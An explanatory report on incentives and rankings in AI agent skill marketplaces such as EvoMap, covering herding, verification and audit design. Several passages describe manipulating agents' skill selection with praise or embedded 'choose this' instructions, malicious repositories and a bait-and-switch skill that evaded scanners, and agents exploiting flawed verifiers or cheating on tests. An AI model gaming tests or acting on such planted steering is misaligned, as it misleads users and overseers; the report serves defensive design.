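In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If two tasks compete for the worker's time, the worker will divide time between them only when an extra hour is equally worthwhile in both. Higher pay for the measured task therefore draws effort away from the unmeasured one, even if the worker is honest. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer may do better to offer weak incentives or a fixed wage.

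On EvoMap, the two tasks are publishing fixes and testing them. Suppose an untested fix takes an agent one unit of computing and a properly tested one takes four. Each costs 2 credits to publish and has a 75 per cent chance of promotion, and nets 13 credits on average before any calls. With four units of computing, the agent can earn 52 credits from four untested fixes or 13 from one tested fix. If only tested fixes attract calls, and each call earns 2 credits, the tested fix needs 20 calls to earn at least as much as the four untested ones.

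If EvoMap cut the promotion reward from 20 credits to 4, each fix would bring in only 1 credit before any calls, and the tested fix would need only two calls. Raising the payment per call to 20 credits would have the same effect but cost the platform far more. This reasoning applies even if the agent doesn't want credits, because its operator may want them, and the sample program in EvoMap's guide automatically claims the highest-value task the agent is eligible for.

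Some evidence for this effect comes from government. In *GDPism and Low-Carbon Development*, Zang, Sun and colleagues studied 2,069 Chinese counties from 2008 to 2023, some of which stopped judging performance by economic output. Carbon intensity (emissions relative to output) fell significantly after the change and stayed lower. County governments are a distant comparison for software agents, but the result fits the theory, since progress on one goal followed the removal of a reward for another, measured goal.

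Moving EvoMap's rewards from promotions to calls would make fake calls more profitable. Fake downloads are already free in EvoMap's separate Skill Store, where a download costs 5 credits and EvoMap passes all 5 to the author. An operator who buys its own skill through a second account gets the whole price back and adds one download to the skill's count. A commission like the one on bounties would at least make each fake purchase cost something.

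### Changes since the study

Ye and colleagues stopped collecting data on 30 March 2026. In June, EvoMap still published the same four weights, the same threshold of 25 and the 20-credit reward for promotion. *Credits & Billing Explained* mentions income from the use of published items but no payment for promotion, possibly because the policy had changed or because the document is just a short summary. In April, EvoMap added an optional role to its client software, off by default, in which other operators' machines run an item's validation commands and report whether they pass. The results were meant to count towards promotion.

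## How agents choose from a ranking and why early leads last

A ranking affects users only when an agent picks something from it. An agent that searches EvoMap for the web shop's timeout error may receive a short list of similar fixes and take one, often with no person looking. That pick can move the item up the list for the next agent that searches, so any bias in how agents choose can compound.

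### Position in the list

An agent looking for a skill first sees only names and short descriptions, and loads the full instructions later if it needs them (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026, *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*). Its choice therefore depends on publishers' descriptions of their own work, the order of the list, and any counts or ratings the registry shows. Researchers usually study this choice by offering an agent options that do the same job and changing one detail.

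In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) required two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, to call one of two listed tools in response to a request. When the listings were identical, both models picked the first about 86 per cent of the time. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) also found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the first of two identical tools more often.

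The top position doesn't help with every model. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21 per cent of the time. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) ran randomised experiments on shopping agents in a mock online shop. Wang cites it as further evidence that position biases vary by model.

Position also matters less when the options really differ. If only one of the two tools covered the region or language that the task required, GPT-5.4-nano's choice didn't depend on the order. Position therefore has the most influence among near-duplicates, and EvoMap has a great many of them.

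### Claims, ratings and popularity

Wang also added praise with no checkable information to one of the two listings: superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements from unnamed experts and promises of happy users. All four together raised that listing's share of picks by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. A single phrase calling the tool popular, with no usage count, raised it by 18 and 16 points. Adding a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised the share about as much as adding one superlative.

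Praise could also lead a model to pick a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too low, such as a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file, adding all four kinds of praise raised the share of GPT-5.4-nano's picks that went to it from 16 to 51 per cent, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0 to 21 per cent. Neither model ever picked a tool that lacked the required region or language, however much praise it had.

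Wang fixed the main hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes the overall effect of praise fairly convincing. On topics held back until the analysis was final, the combined praise added 35 and 31 points, although no single kind of praise had a clear effect. But the tests used two small models and only two tools at a time, and the results are provisional until independent raters confirm that the praise contains no checkable claims.

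Saha and colleagues found a similar effect with real skills. They took 100 skills from ClawHub and made copies with one extra sentence in the description. The sentence claimed that the skill was the best of its kind, told agents to choose it, or described it as actively maintained or trusted. Four models, including GPT-5, each chose between an original and its copy 2,000 times. They picked the copy in 77.6 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference. Boasts and direct instructions worked best, but claims about maintenance and trust also helped.

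Part of this preference may come from the copy's name or position, if the agents saw the pairs as the published examples show them. Those examples also add "-pro" to the copy's name, and the only one that lists a pair puts the copy first.

A description doesn't have to exaggerate a skill's merits to make agents more likely to select it. In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the selection rate of target skills from 15.2 to 63.5 per cent across eight models by bringing the wording of descriptions and requests closer together. An agent that reads only descriptions can't easily distinguish a skill that suits the task from one whose description merely sounds like the request.

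Ratings can counteract sales language. In Wang's exploratory experiments, star ratings reduced the share of picks going to the more heavily advertised tool by 13 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label reduced it by 26 to 34 points in four models and hardly at all in DeepSeek-V3. Agents' attention to ratings is useful only if ratings are harder to fake than praise. On ERC-8004, a rating costs a few cents at most, so ratings are not much harder to fake.

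Honest publishers also have a reason to add praise. Wang points out that each publisher gains picks by adding it, whatever the others do. Once they all add it, their shares are equal again, and agents have less useful text to choose from.

### How use turns into rank

A feedback loop forms when the platform counts agents' picks in the ranking, as EvoMap does through the usage part of its score and ClawHub does through its download bonus.

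Even a small ranking bonus for downloads can quickly cancel most of an advantage in a skill's text. Saha and colleagues built a ranking modelled on ClawHub's, took the registry's 50 newest skills and made versions with text tuned to match searches but no downloads. At launch, the tuned versions beat the untuned baseline in 94 per cent of cases. After an hour, when the researchers counted the downloads that the real skills had collected, the tuned versions won in only 40 per cent.

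The Pólya urn is a simple model of such a loop. Suppose two fixes, A and B, are equally good and each has been used once. Every new agent picks each fix with probability equal to that fix's share of past uses. The first agent picks A with probability 1/2. If it does, A has two of the three uses, so the second agent picks A with probability 2/3.

After two picks, A has gained both with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and B has gained both with the same probability. That leaves 1/3 for one pick each. All three outcomes are equally likely, and this pattern continues. After n picks, the probability of any particular order in which A gains k of them is

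k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The numerator is the product of the fixes' use counts as agents pick them, and the denominator is the product of the totals. There are n! / (k! × (n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the fraction by this number gives 1 / (n + 1), whatever the value of k.

A's final share is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. It ends above 90 per cent in one case in ten and below 10 per cent just as often, so in one case in five, one fix gets over 90 per cent of all use even though the two are equally good. If agents ignored the counts and tossed a coin, A's share after 1,000 picks would almost always lie between 47 and 53 per cent.

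A head start makes the outcome much less uncertain. If A already has ten uses when B arrives with one, B's chance of settling at more than half of all use is 1 in 2^10, or about one in a thousand.

A better contribution can overcome a head start, but slowly. Suppose B is twice as attractive as A, so agents give its past use double the weight. By the time A's use has grown tenfold, from 10 to 100, B's has grown a hundredfold on average, from 1 to 100. B therefore catches up after about 200 uses in total, and most contributions on agent platforms never come close to 200 uses.

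Sorting by use can create a stronger feedback loop than the urn because a lead of a single use puts a fix in first place. Suppose two identical fixes are sorted this way and 86 per cent of agents take whichever is listed first, as in Wang's test. A fix that is one use behind has a 16 per cent chance (0.14 / 0.86) of ever catching up, so the first pick usually settles which fix leads for good. From five uses behind, the chance is about one in 9,000.

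### Songs and upvotes

It's hard to prove from a live platform that popularity makes an item more popular, because popular items may simply be better. In their 2006 Music Lab study, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided this problem by running several copies of the same market. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, visitors saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, visitors saw no counts, so the researchers could use downloads there to measure each song's appeal.

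Every world had the same songs and began with no downloads. Success was more unequal and harder to predict in the worlds with counts. Both effects were larger in a second experiment that sorted the songs by downloads. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th in the world without counts, first in one of the worlds with counts and 40th in another.

Appeal still mattered, and its influence grew over time. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) split each world's downloads in the Music Lab data into an earlier and a later half. In the first experiment, the correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.77 in the later. With sorted lists, it rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Later downloads matched appeal better than earlier ones in 15 of the 16 worlds with download counts.

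Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran the randomised upvote experiment that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. Working with a social news site, they gave an initial upvote to a random selection from more than 100,000 comments. That vote made the next reader more likely to upvote and raised the comments' final scores by 25 per cent on average. Comments that began with a random downvote recovered because other readers upvoted them to compensate. Since chance decided which comments received the first upvote, their quality can't explain the higher scores.

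### The same experiment with language models

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab study with 168,480 agents built on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs so that none would be in the models' training data. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and favourite types of music. It read the song titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents saw no counts. Eight groups of 720 saw recommendation counts beside titles in random order, and another eight saw the titles sorted by count.

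For every model, the counts shifted recommendations away from what agents chose on their own. Hashemi and colleagues measured this shift with a standard statistic for the difference between two distributions. The average shift was about nine times as large as it was for people when the order was random, and four times as large when the list was sorted. The first 30 agents' picks predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did in 12 of the 13 models when the order was random, and in all 13 when the list was sorted. Among people, early picks were the better predictor only when the list was sorted.

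The agents also did not reliably correct themselves. With sorted lists, the link between popularity and appeal grew stronger in some groups and weaker in others, and the average change was close to zero.

When agents saw no counts, most models spread their choices fairly evenly over the 48 places in the list, so position alone doesn't account for these results. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang's finding, because Wang's models chose among identical listings that differed only in position, while these agents could choose between different titles.

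More capable models were less affected. With sorted lists, a model's score on a general test of ability had a correlation of −0.85 with its shift away from independent choices. GPT-5 shifted about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, shifted more than eight times as much. Herding should therefore weaken as agents improve, although operators who want to save money will keep using small models for routine tasks like choosing a skill.

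The comparison with people is rough, because people heard real songs and the agents only read lyrics. All the agents in a group also ran on the same model, which isn't true of most platforms. A bigger difference from a platform like EvoMap is that a song recommendation has no right answer. An agent that downloads a timeout fix can find out whether the timeout goes away, and reports of failure could end a bad fix's lead.

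EvoMap records whether a download led to a successful reuse, but that record may do little to correct the ranking. Ye and colleagues report that 97 per cent of the Capsules that agents had called had also been reused successfully. Whether nearly all of these Capsules are good or agents report success too easily, the record does little to distinguish one called Capsule from another.

### EvoMap's early items

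Ye and colleagues grouped EvoMap's items by topic, using a model that measures how similar their summaries are. About 41 per cent of items fell into one of 4,361 clusters. Of the clustered items that agents had called, 92.8 per cent were older than 90 per cent of the other items in their cluster.

An early lead that feeds on itself would produce this pattern, but older items have also had more time to collect calls, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much that could explain. Suppose a cluster grows at a steady rate, calls also arrive at a steady rate, and each call goes to a random item among those already published. For the first tenth of the period, the oldest tenth of the items get every call because nothing else exists. By the end they get one call in ten. Averaged over the whole period, their share is

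0.1 + 0.1 × ln(10) = 0.33

Longer exposure would thus give the oldest tenth about a third of the calls and at most that share of the items called, far below 92.8 per cent. But clusters may not grow steadily. If operators published most of the similar items in bulk near the end of the 47 days that the data cover, the older items would have received almost all the calls because most of the others did not exist yet. A fairer test would count only the calls that each item received in its first two weeks.

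The concentration of calls is harder to explain by exposure. In the average cluster, agents had called only 0.31 per cent of the items, yet those items averaged 648 calls each. Agents picking at random would have spread that many calls over far more items, so something must lead them back to the same few.

Ye and colleagues argue that a high intrinsic score gets an item selected, that being early makes it more likely to be selected first, and that later calls then go to the same item. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Early items may match common searches better, or many later ones may be inferior copies that operators published to collect credits. Only an experiment like Music Lab, with the same items in several separate markets, could show how much of the lead comes from earlier selections leading to later ones.

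### A chatbot recommends a faked project

People can start the loop artificially by inflating counts, and AI systems that search the web may then pass the result on. Neely (2026), in *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)*, summarises a report of 13 October 2026 by the security company Island on 88 GitHub repositories in a campaign to spread malware that gives attackers remote control of a computer. The attackers had left the projects' features working and added fake stars, copies by other accounts and invented development histories.

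One of the repositories offered a connection to the shop software Shopify. Island's researchers asked ChatGPT, in a new session without logging in, for the best options of this kind. The malicious repository was among the top recommendations, and Google's AI Overview also mentioned it.

Island says it can't tell which signal led to the recommendation, or whether the attackers were trying to influence AI systems. ChatGPT may have relied on the project's description and working features and ignored its stars. The case shows that a chatbot can recommend a project with a faked reputation, but showing that the fakes helped would require a comparison with an identical project without them.

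Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) describes an earlier case involving about 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 of them posed as agent skills or as servers that connect agents to tools, and these appeared over 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. In one of Island's tests, the coding agent Claude Code searched the web for a tool and recommended a harmless repository, but it also treated a malicious one as a legitimate alternative. An agent's second choice matters because a user will probably try it if the first fails.

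### Showing new items at random

A platform can weaken the loop by showing some items regardless of their past use. It might shuffle items that match a search about equally well, or reserve one place in each list for a randomly chosen new item. Wang recommends that registries randomise or rotate the order, but hasn't tested this in a working registry.

In the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, sorting by count increased the average shift away from independent choices by 65 per cent compared with random order, with an increase in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. Shuffling would remove that extra effect. But the agents still herded strongly when the order was random, because they could see the counts. A platform may therefore have to hide the counts from agents as well. Letting each agent read the lyrics of twelve songs instead of four also reduced herding.

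Random exposure will give some agents a worse item than the ranking would have. Suppose the leading timeout fix works 80 per cent of the time and new fixes average 50 per cent. If the platform sends 100 of 1,000 weekly fetches to new fixes, the overall success rate falls from 80 to 77 per cent.

These trials give the platform data on fixes that nobody would otherwise have tried. At 20 trials each, it can test 20 new fixes in four weeks, with about 120 extra failures. If one of the fixes works 95 per cent of the time and replaces the leader, users gain 150 successes every week. But 20 trials are only a rough test. A fix that works only 80 per cent of the time has about a one in fourteen chance of succeeding in at least 19 of them, so the platform should test the best new fixes further before promoting them.

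The numbers are much less favourable for rare problems. On EvoMap, items outside the topic clusters that were called at least once averaged 247 calls each, fewer than the 400 trials in this example. Agents were also adding roughly 19,000 Capsules a day. Giving each one twenty trials would take 380,000 fetches a day, which would use up the 15.7 million fetches in EvoMap's published example in about six weeks. A platform of this size would have to screen out most submissions before giving any of them random exposure.

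Random exposure can also reward mass publication. If every new item has the same chance of appearing, an operator who uploads 1,000 useless fixes gets 1,000 times as many chances as one who uploads a single good fix. The platform could limit exposure per operator, but it would need to know which accounts belong to the same operator. Random exposure is riskier for skills that contain code, because it can show malware to agents that would not otherwise have seen it.

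Random places do provide better data, though, because old and new items get the same exposure in them. A difference in how often the items succeed therefore can't come from a head start. EvoMap could use such places to test whether its older items are better than its newer ones.

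## Independent checks of the work

Showing new fixes to more agents produces more reports of success, but those reports can be mistaken or faked. In independent re-execution, someone other than the author reruns the contribution to check whether it works. This tests the contribution directly, but it costs money and produces another metric that people can game.

### Re-running one fix

To check the web shop's timeout fix, an independent checker would go through four steps:

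1. Fix the environment. The checker builds a copy of the shop with recorded versions of all its software, and adds a simulated payment service that answers slowly on purpose.
2. Run the fix on tests that its author did not write and has not seen.
3. Run the same tests without the fix. If the shop survives anyway, the fix may be doing nothing.
4. Record both results, the number of runs and a fingerprint of the exact file. A fingerprint is a short code, computed from the file, that changes if anyone edits it.

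The coding-agent contest in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) works much like the first two steps. Teams submit only configuration files. The organisers' scorer loads them, gives every team the same language model, and runs the agent on reported issues in public Python projects, each at a fixed version. An issue counts as solved if the agent's patch passes hidden tests. A team's own computer can still differ from the scorer in ways that don't stop a run, so a good result on that computer may not hold on the scorer.

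### How many runs are enough

Suppose the fix passes all of its first ten runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten successes in a row is p¹⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.74, so a fix that works less than 74 per cent of the time would rarely pass all ten. Statisticians call 74 per cent the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound. For n runs without a failure, it is

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

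| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One failure in ten runs lowers the bound from 74 to 61 per cent. The formula also assumes the runs are independent. Ten runs against the same simulated payment service are weak evidence of how the fix would behave in ten different shops.

The comparison with the unpatched shop needs its own calculation. Suppose the fix passes ten runs out of ten and the unpatched shop passes six out of ten. If the fix made no difference, the four failures would fall at random among the 20 runs, and all four would land on the unpatched side about 4 per cent of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence for the fix. If the unpatched shop passed seven runs, the chance would be about 11 per cent, and the checker would need more runs.

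Scores for whole agents are noisy too. In the coding contest, one agent's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks out of 58. The difference between two equally good agents' scores therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.1 tasks, so a two-task lead is weak evidence that one agent is better. If a leaderboard kept each team's best score, a team that submitted the same agent on 30 days would, on average, end up about three tasks above the agent's true level.

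### Which contributions a checker can test

| Contribution | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in a formal language | A computer checks every step | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Mathematical construction | A program tests the exact conditions | Errors in the program |
| Code fix | Hidden tests, with and without the fix | Situations that the tests don't cover |
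| Skill made of written instructions | Agents attempt tasks with and without it | Other tasks and other models |
| Advice, marketing copy, opinion | A person or model judges it | Whether the judgement is right |

The systems in Li's survey follow a similar order. Systems that store code typically use unit tests (short programs that each check one piece of code) or trial runs. Systems that store lessons in plain language have only indirect evidence, and those that only label what an agent is good at have no check.

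*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled more than a million public skills. Most were consistent and aimed at a clear task, but far fewer had a success condition that a checker could verify or were suited to a test task. A registry can therefore re-run only some of the skills it lists.

### What verification changed on ARC-AGI

The non-profit foundation ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning benchmarks. It keeps self-reported scores separate from scores that it has verified on hidden tasks. ARC Prize explains that self-reported scores often come from different test data and prompts, so they aren't comparable with each other.

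The table compares systems' scores on public and hidden tasks from the first version of the benchmark. The figures come from ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* and the foundation's review of its 2024 contest.

| System | Public tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MARA(BARC) + MIT | 62.8% | 47.5% |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber (winner of a 2020 contest) | 39% | 17% |
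| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |

Both the scores and the ranking changed on the hidden tasks. The MARA team led Berman by 4.3 points on public tasks but trailed by 6.1 on hidden ones. The public tasks in this version are easier, so a drop doesn't prove cheating. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a gap of up to 10 points between public and hidden scores counts as good agreement, and only the MARA team and icecuber exceeded that. Each system is run only once under the policy, so small differences may be noise.

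Verification can also test the explanation for a score. In June 2025, a paper on a small "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" with a brain-inspired design claimed 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize foundation ran the model on hidden tasks, then tested it with parts changed or removed, and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32 per cent on the hidden tasks, according to the summary in *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. The hierarchical design added little compared with an ordinary model of similar size, and most of the performance came from a loop that repeatedly refined the answer.

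By November 2026, the top self-reported score for ARC-AGI-3 on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had reached 100 per cent on the public games. The score may be genuine, but ARC Prize states that it can't confirm such results, and developers can tune an agent to games they have seen. One entrant in the 2026 contest told ARC Prize (2026) that tests on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard score.

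### Evidence before a skill enters a library

SkillsVote checks an agent's work before letting it add what it has learned to a shared library. After each task, it divides the record of the work into subtasks. For each subtask, it notes any evidence of success and whether the result came from a stored skill, the agent's own exploration or the surrounding software. Only a successful subtask that produced a reusable discovery can change the library.

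Liu and colleagues tested this with three models on two sets of programming tasks. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the same model without skills. The "ungated" column is for skills that an agent made from its completed work without this sorting of evidence. The last column is for about 10,000 public skills that came from GitHub repositories with more than 1,000 stars and had passed format and quality checks.

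| Model and benchmark | Gated library | Ungated library | Popular public skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +1.1 | −4.1 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +0.9 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-Bench Pro | +2.7 | +1.0 | −3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, SWE-Bench Pro | +2.6 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.5, SWE-Bench Pro | +1.2 | −2.6 | −2.3 |

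The gated library probably has a real but small benefit, though no single gain is convincing. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, and each model attempted each task once per setting. If the two sets of results were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, as large as the biggest gains. Using the same tasks in both settings probably reduces this noise. All six comparisons showed a gain, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 64 if they were independent.

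The popular public skills did worst with the strongest model, GPT-5.5. Its success rate on the hard tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 72.1 per cent without the skills to 62.1 per cent with them. Skills can evidently look sound and come from well-known projects yet still make a good agent worse, and finding this out required testing the agent with and without them.

### Verifiers that score every entry

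Some problems allow an exact check of every submission. EinsteinArena, which opened in March 2026, gives agents unsolved mathematical problems and scores their answers with public programs called verifiers, which run in isolated environments. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that agents had set 11 new records by May. The site doesn't ask who operates an agent, but this matters much less on such problems than it would for votes, because extra accounts can't make a wrong answer correct.

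The verifiers needed repeated repairs. In one problem, agents tried to fit as many equal balls as possible around a central ball of the same size, with every ball touching the central one and none overlapping. In eleven dimensions, they raised the best known number from 593 to 604. In the process, they found arrangements with overlaps too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect, although any overlap makes an arrangement invalid. The developers had to rebuild the verifier to work with 80 digits. An agent then converted the coordinates to exact whole numbers, which removed the remaining overlap.

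It's better to find such faults before anyone competes. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) had an agent build verifiers for three problems in quantum computing. Each verifier had to handle a case with a known solution, reject deliberately broken answers and, where possible, reproduce published results. These tests exposed defects in two of the three first drafts. One draft checked only part of what a circuit does, so it would have accepted a circuit that skipped a necessary clean-up step and used half the resources a correct one needs.

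After these tests, Crichigno and Flammia froze the verifiers. If a verifier changes later, all its scores are cancelled and every entry must be rescored, so old and new entries remain comparable. Crichigno and Flammia also report different costs separately, because a weighted sum would give agents a reason to trade one cost against another. EvoMap's combined score has this weakness.

### When agents aim at the test

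A published test can become a target like any other measure. Crichigno and Flammia cite a recent challenge, ECDSA.fail, in which agents improved quantum circuits for breaking codes. Some approximate circuits suited the particular inputs used in testing. Crichigno and Flammia also cite similar exploitation of flawed evaluators in other systems where agents search for better programs. *ImpossibleBench* shows that frontier models will also cheat on ordinary software tests when they have no honest way to pass.

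Testing a random sample of inputs gives only partial protection against faults. Suppose a circuit is wrong for one input in 1,000. A check of 1,000 random inputs will miss the fault 37 per cent of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If an agent submits five different circuits with faults of this size, and each is tested on a new sample, at least one will pass about 90 per cent of the time. If the agent knows the inputs in advance, it can make a faulty circuit pass every time.

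Exact verifiers can be public because satisfying them is the goal. Tests of ordinary software cover only some situations, so a platform has to hide them, and hidden tests become less reliable with use. ARC Prize must send its hidden tasks to outside companies to test their models, so it requires those companies not to keep the data and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also watches the gap between public and hidden scores, because a narrowing gap may mean that the hidden tasks have leaked.

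### Two simple checks for EvoMap

Ye and colleagues suggest that EvoMap could run the validation commands itself and compare authors' claims with the file changes recorded by Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code.

Comparing file changes would expose a false line count, the self-reported claim that affects the score most. EvoMap would first have to make authors upload the code from before and after the change, which some companies would refuse. The comparison also wouldn't show whether a change is useful, so a dishonest author could attach a real but pointless five-line edit and get nearly full marks for size.

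Running the commands would catch false claims that a test had passed, but only for Genes with a real test, and the researchers' audit found that at most 15.8 per cent have one. EvoMap could require every Gene to have a test that fails without the Capsule and passes with it. Even then, an author could write a test that only checks whether the Capsule's file exists, so somebody else has to write the test for it to show that the fix works.

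### Scanners that disagree

Security scanners are an easier check to run. They look for dangerous content in a skill but don't measure whether it does its job well. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Number of skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
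| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

A marketplace that blocked every skill flagged by any of the five scanners would lose 31 per cent of its skills. If it required all five to agree, it would block only 33 skills.

Holzbauer and colleagues then had a language model review 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, by examining parts of the surrounding GitHub project. Each check cost about one cent. Only 15 cases, or 0.52 per cent, still looked suspicious, which suggests that most of the alarms were false.

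But 0.52 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how many were malicious, because the model was given at most a few hundred lines from each project, and an attacker can write a harmless-looking project around a harmful skill. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them harmless. By the formula for runs without a failure, this shows only that probably at least 85 per cent of the flagged projects were harmless.

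### Changes after the check

A check covers only the version that somebody examined, and a skill's behaviour can change after approval. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a demonstration of this by the security company AIR in June 2026. AIR published a skill that contained no malicious code but sent agents to a web page that AIR controlled, then changed the page after scanners had cleared the skill. The demonstration was harmless by design and collected only users' email addresses.

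Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, confirmed from the public file that the skill contained no malicious code and pointed to an outside page. The file was still available in September. AIR is the only source for the claims that every scanner it tried passed the skill and that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting a large number.

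Someone other than the author can also replace a skill. Skills.sh and another marketplace, SkillsDirectory, often send users to the author's GitHub repository instead of keeping their own copy. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could have registered, and reserved the associated account names to prevent this. The affected Skills.sh skills had a median of only 25 downloads, but one had 2,032.

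ClawHub distributes its own copies, which reduces the risk of such a takeover. A marketplace can also store a fingerprint of the file it checked and repeat the check whenever the fingerprint changes. This wouldn't have caught AIR's change, because the skill's file stayed the same. To prevent such a change, the marketplace would have to also keep copies of linked instructions, or stop skills from taking instructions from outside pages.

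### Paying the checkers

EvoMap offers 10 to 30 credits for a validation report, in which an agent states what happened when it ran an item. Three reports on one item would cost at least 30 credits, more than the 20 the author earns when the item is promoted. A checker can also collect the reward without running anything, by writing "passed" or copying an earlier verdict, in which case three reports would contain no more information than one.

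The platform can prevent copying by keeping reports secret until all of them are in. To catch checkers who always write "passed", it can mix in items it knows are broken. Suppose running a test costs a checker the equivalent of 2 credits, and 5 per cent of the items are planted in this way. A checker who skips the tests saves 2 credits per item but risks a fine on one item in 20. Any fine above 40 credits therefore makes running them the better choice.

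The same reasoning applies to authors. A random audit deters cheating when

chance of an audit × penalty > gain from cheating

The table applies this to EvoMap, where a useless upload earns about 13 credits on average.

| Share of uploads audited | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 1,300 credits |
| 5% | More than 260 credits |
| 10% | More than 130 credits |
| 25% | More than 52 credits |

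If the audit detects only half of the useless items it examines, these penalties have to double. The platform must also be able to collect them, which is hard when an operator can abandon a fined account and open another. Requiring a deposit would solve this but make it harder for honest newcomers to join.

A gentler option would be for EvoMap to hold back an account's credits for a month and cancel all of them after one failed audit. This would make mass publication from a single account very risky. If 5 per cent of uploads were audited, an operator with 100 useless items would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of escaping every audit. The operator could largely defeat the rule by spreading the items over 100 accounts, because each failed audit would then cancel the credits for only one item.

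Spot checks take little computing power if each check is short. Auditing 5 per cent of EvoMap's new Capsules for half an hour each would keep about 20 machines busy, compared with about 400 for checking everything. Running each audited fix ten times with the patch and ten times without would raise the total to about 400 again. It makes sense to use one run to catch obvious filler and repeat runs only for items that pass.

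It would also check highly ranked items more often. In the earlier example of 1,000 contributions with 50 fakes, a random audit of 50 items would find two or three fakes, while an audit of the top 50 would find about 15. A cheat can avoid such an audit only by ranking lower, which means giving up the high rank that cheating was meant to gain.

ARC Prize concentrates its checks on exceptional results because it can't afford to verify every entry. It allows up to $10,000 for a single run. It can permanently exclude anyone who manipulates a score, which is a serious penalty for a well-known laboratory but not for an anonymous operator.

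## Rules for weighing ratings

When a platform can't re-run a piece of work, it has to pool the judgements of other agents, but it can decide how much each judgement counts. Some weighting rules make ratings much harder to rig than others do, though nearly all of them also make things harder for some honest participants.

### Means and medians

Suppose seven clients rate the web shop's repair agent 62, 70, 74, 75, 78, 80 and 86 out of 100. The mean and the median (the middle rating in sorted order) are both 75. The agent's operator then adds two fake ratings.

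| Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Seven honest ratings | 75.0 | 75 |
| With two fakes of 100 | 80.6 | 78 |
| With two fakes of 10,000 | 2,280.6 | 78 |

The breakdown point of an average is the smallest share of the ratings that someone must control to push the result as far as they like. For the mean, a single rating is enough, so the share shrinks towards zero as honest ratings accumulate. For the median, the share is about half. With six fakes, the operator could raise the median to 86 at most, the highest honest rating, and would need a seventh to raise it further. A registry that rejects ratings above 100 rules out the last row of the table, but the two fakes still raise the mean by 5.6 points.

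The median is not always steadier than the mean. If five clients give ratings of 20, 20, 20, 90 and 90, two fake ratings of 100 raise the mean from 48 to 63 and the median from 20 to 90. Services that either work or fail will tend to get split ratings like these, and Xiong and colleagues found large clusters of ratings on Base both at 100 and near zero. The median also hides rare disasters. An agent that wipes the database of one client in ten and pleases the other nine can have the same median as an agent that pleases everyone.

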